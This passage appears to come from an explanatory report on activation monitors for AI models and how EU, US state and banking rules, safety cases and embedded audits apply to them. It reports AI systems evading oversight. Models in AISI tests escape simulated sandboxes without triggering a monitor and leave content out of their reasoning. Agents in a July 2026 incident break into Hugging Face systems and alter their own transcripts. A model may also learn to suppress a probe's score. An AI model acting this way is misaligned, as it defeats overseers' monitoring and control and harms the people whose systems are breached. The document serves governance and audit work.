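The companies most likely to use activation monitors already have other duties under the AI Act. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, including with adversarial tests, and must also reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. ComplexDiscovery, a legal technology publication, notes that the 2026 amendment did not substantially change the oversight of general-purpose models or delay the EU AI Office's full enforcement role, which began on 2 August 2026.

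Companies can follow a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply. Under its safety and security chapter, a company writes a risk framework, decides what level of risk it will accept, evaluates its models and sends the AI Office a report that justifies releasing each one. The chapter lists monitoring and filtering a model's inputs and outputs as a possible safeguard. Safeguards must withstand adversarial pressure such as jailbreaks, and the company must describe their limitations.

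None of this requires a legible monitor. The published tests of the Gemini probes contain much of what such a report would need, including the kinds of attack the selected probe often misses. A company could write an equally candid report about a legible monitor, but the Code would give it no formal credit for the legibility.

### Reasons for a suspended account

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system from the annex, and the decision significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation then has to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Someone who lost a job opportunity because of the ranking model could ask for this explanation. A user whose chatbot account was suspended for misuse probably could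 not, because the annex doesn't list detecting chatbot misuse.

Article 86's start date is less clear than those of Articles 12 to 15. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, describes the postponement as covering sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. Article 86 is in a later chapter, which suggests that it has applied since August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are in the postponed sections. A court might therefore decide that nobody can use Article 86 before December 2027.

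Data protection law is more likely to help the suspended user. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Where it permits them, the person can usually demand human intervention and contest the result. They can also request meaningful information about the logic involved.

Having an employee approve each alarm may not free an operator from these duties. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that human involvement had been little more than symbolic when Uber drivers lost their accounts after automated systems flagged possible fraud. Later that year, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's score can be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. By the same reasoning, a probe's score could count as the decision if reviewers almost always follow it.

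In 2025, the Court of Justice also ruled on what an explanation must contain, in a case about an Austrian customer who was refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. The company must explain which personal data it used and how, in a form the person can understand. A complex mathematical formula is not enough, so a linear probe's 3,584 weights would clearly not meet the requirement. A short rule with accurate descriptions might, but so might a plain account of how an opaque system used the person's messages.

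Under the Digital Services Act, a hosting service that suspends an account for illegal content or a breach of its terms must usually tell the user which facts it relied on and whether it used automated means. It must also publish indicators of its automated moderation's accuracy and possible error rate. These duties clearly apply to social networks and file-sharing sites, but lawyers disagree about whether an AI chatbot is a hosting service. Under the European Union's amendment, supervision of an AI system included in a very large platform starts with the platform's own risk assessments and audits.

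Faithfulness matters legally here because the operator has to give the reasons that actually led to the decision. If a probe fires on the layout of an email and a verbalizer then describes a phishing plan, the operator could send the user a clear but false explanation. It is safer to use the alarm only to prompt a reviewer, who can read the conversation, decide whether it broke the rules and cite the messages that did. The user then gets the real reason for the suspension, even though nobody knows exactly why the probe fired.

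### Frontier-AI laws in California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that train the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The framework must also cover risks from their own use of their models, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight.

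The law requires companies to report some monitoring failures to the state. One is a model using deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to produce that behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Companies normally have 15 days to report, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, has similar requirements for large developers and generally gives them 72 hours.

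These laws leave the choice of monitor to the companies. They set no maximum miss rate and don't require companies to publish their monitors' miss rates. A company could disclose that it uses activation probes without saying what data it trained them on, which would leave outsiders no way to judge them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its duties in both California and the EU, applies to some risks inside the company as well as to released models. That matters because an agent working on a company's own systems may have more access than any customer's agent.

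Lawmakers have also begun to consider who should check companies' statements. OpenAI has announced support for two California bills, SB 813 on infrastructure for independent safety assessments and AB 1405 on standards for AI auditors. Such standards would be useful because most financial or security auditors have never examined a probe.

### How bank supervisors treat opaque models

US bank supervisors have long overseen statistical models. In April 2026, they jointly issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (Federal Reserve, 2026), which replaced their 2011 guidance. It recommends that banks check whether a model's design makes sense (conceptual soundness), whether its outputs match what later happens (outcomes analysis), and whether it keeps working as conditions change (ongoing monitoring).

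Under the guidance, a model can be conceptually sound without being readable. A bank can examine a model's theory where that is useful, but for other models it may be more practical to use "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models". Interpretability is one kind of evidence among several. The guidance also says that risk increases with complexity, and that models with more influence on important decisions need more rigorous checks. A bank could use an opaque model for an important purpose, but it would be expected to know the model's limits and have independent experts challenge it.

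An operator could apply the same checks to an opaque probe. Experts would assess its design by examining where the training examples came from, who labelled them, and whether a shortcut predicts the labels. They might also compare the probe with a language model that reads the same exchanges. They would analyse outcomes by comparing alarms with what reviewers found. Ongoing monitoring would include resetting the threshold after each update, since Shire and Kim found that an update can raise a probe's false positive rate from 1% to 15%.

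Outcomes are harder to observe for a monitor than for a loan. A bank eventually learns which borrowers defaulted, though not whether the people it rejected would have repaid. A monitor's operator investigates flagged exchanges but seldom learns what happened in the others, so it can measure false alarms but needs random sampling or planted tests to measure misses.

The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the regulator of national banks, has less force than a law and says supervisors will not criticise a bank for not following it. It excludes generative AI and agents because they are changing quickly, though supervisors plan to ask banks how they use them. A probe is an ordinary classifier, so the guidance might cover a probe on a bank's chatbot even though it doesn't cover the chatbot. The guidance also excludes simple rules with no statistical basis. GAVEL would probably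 not be exempt, because a trained neural network decides whether each element is present, even though people write the rules.

### Two kinds of argument in a safety case

Engineers in aviation and nuclear power use safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally these would be full safety cases, but OpenAI calls that an aspiration because new behaviour can emerge each time models become more capable.

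Suppose a developer wants to claim that a monitor will miss fewer than 1% of an agent's attempts to steal passwords. It could argue from tests. If the monitor catches every attempt in a set of n independent ones, the developer can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below m when

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − m)

For m = 1%, n is 299. The calculation assumes that real attempts will resemble the tests, and running more tests of the same kind can't establish that. If the agent behaves differently when it suspects a test, the assumption may be badly wrong.

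The developer could instead argue from a readable rule. Imagine a rule that raises an alarm when two features fire, one for reading a password and one for acting outside the assigned task. Suppose each feature fails to fire in at most 2% of the cases it should detect, and that in at most 1% of thefts the model doesn't represent these facts at all. The miss rate is then no higher than the sum:

miss rate ≤ 2% + 2% + 1% = 5%

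This holds even if the errors are related. The argument is also easier to challenge, because a critic can dispute each number separately. Developers can produce thousands of cases in which an agent harmlessly reads a password, so the figures for the features are fairly easy to test. The 1% is much harder to justify because it is a claim about every way a model might represent a theft, including ways nobody has seen.

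A monitor with a readable rule therefore still needs tests, but the rule lets developers test the parts of the monitor for which they have many examples. For requests to write malware, an argument from tests of the whole monitor would be stronger. A good safety case could use both kinds of evidence and add protections that don't depend on the monitor, such as keeping passwords where the agent can't read them.

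A safety case that relies on several monitors also has to justify any claim that they fail independently. Two monitors that each miss 10% of attacks could together miss 10% if the same attacks fool both. Independence would be a poor assumption for a probe and a text classifier trained on the same synthetic examples.

### What the AI Security Institute reported in December 2026

Safety cases that depend on monitoring may become harder to make. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) uses 25 expert interviews and other evidence to assess how auditing, monitoring and incident investigation might change as AI develops. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) followed this on 2 December with results from its tests of new models. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it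 is doing and whether it is working as intended. It adds that the limits of many monitoring techniques are still poorly understood.

凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article on the findings, reports that GPT-6 Astra, without writing down any working, solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best among the models AISI had tested was about 6 minutes. Newer models were also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, though this was still hard to sustain over tens of thousands of words.

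In another experiment, AISI had models try to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without triggering an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

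These results strengthen the case for looking at activations, but they don't show that a probe would have caught the escapes. They also concern what models can do in tests, and the experiment on written reasoning used explicit instructions to leave things out. A safety case's evidence about a monitor can become outdated, because a test on last year's model is weak evidence about a model that can do much more without writing out its reasoning.

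In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), AISI says it wants to help develop best practice that could later inform formal standards. It says it isn't seeking to mandate requirements for developers, and it has not proposed a legal standard for monitors.

### Auditing a probe from the inside

Outside auditors used to depend mostly on what companies chose to publish, but some now work inside those companies. OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. The arrangement includes a secure workspace on site, discussions with employees, and rules on conflicts of interest. The assessors publish their own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

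For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw written reasoning, and described how they monitored their own use of AI. Apollo Research points out that evaluators get access to written reasoning only when developers volunteer it, even though reading it is one of the main ways to detect that a model has recognised a test.

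In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) propose that assessors test six claims about a company's monitors. Three of these are that the monitors cover every setting in which the company uses its models, that they would detect a rogue deployment (a model running inside the company without proper authorisation or control), and that they can be trusted. An auditor can check coverage from a list of systems and their logs, whether or not the monitors are legible.

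A company that uses one language model to monitor another has to consider whether the two might cooperate. A linear probe can't cooperate with the model it monitors, because it is only a weighted sum of that model's activations. In this respect it is easier to trust than a language model that writes fluent reports, even though nobody can read the probe's weights. However, the monitored model still produces those activations, and it may have learned during training to keep the probe's score low.

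A July 2026 incident at OpenAI shows what investigators need after something goes wrong. AI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their sandboxes and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) describes how METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts. The agents had looked for ways to falsify their transcripts, and METR found small alterations in about 7% of those it evaluated. The investigators could not run the main model involved, and OpenAI told them its own researchers couldn't either.

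An auditor without access to the model cannot recompute its activations, so they can check a probe's past behaviour only if the operator kept records. For a conversation of 1,000 tokens on Gemma-2-9B, with two bytes per number, the activations from every layer take up about 300 megabytes, those from one layer about 7 megabytes, and a probe's score for each token only a few kilobytes. An operator could reasonably keep the scores for all traffic, and also keep the activations the probe read for any conversation that raised an alarm and for a random sample of the rest.

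With such records, an auditor can learn a lot about an opaque probe. The training data may reveal a shortcut, such as harmful examples that all come from one source. The auditor can also run tests that the developer has never seen, including pairs of texts that differ only in a suspected shortcut. Logs record whether the probe was running, which threshold it used, whether anyone lowered its sensitivity, and what reviewers did with its alarms. In the Hugging Face case, Henry quotes OpenAI as saying that its monitor of written reasoning would have caught the activity more than a day before the breach if it had been running. An auditor doesn't need a readable rule to check whether a monitor was running.

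A readable rule would let an auditor question the policy itself, as GAVEL's developers intend, and look for gaps that no test covers. With an opaque probe, the auditor has to guess where the gaps are and test each guess. For strategic deception, even an auditor with full access to the data, weights and logs would lack reliable examples to test with.
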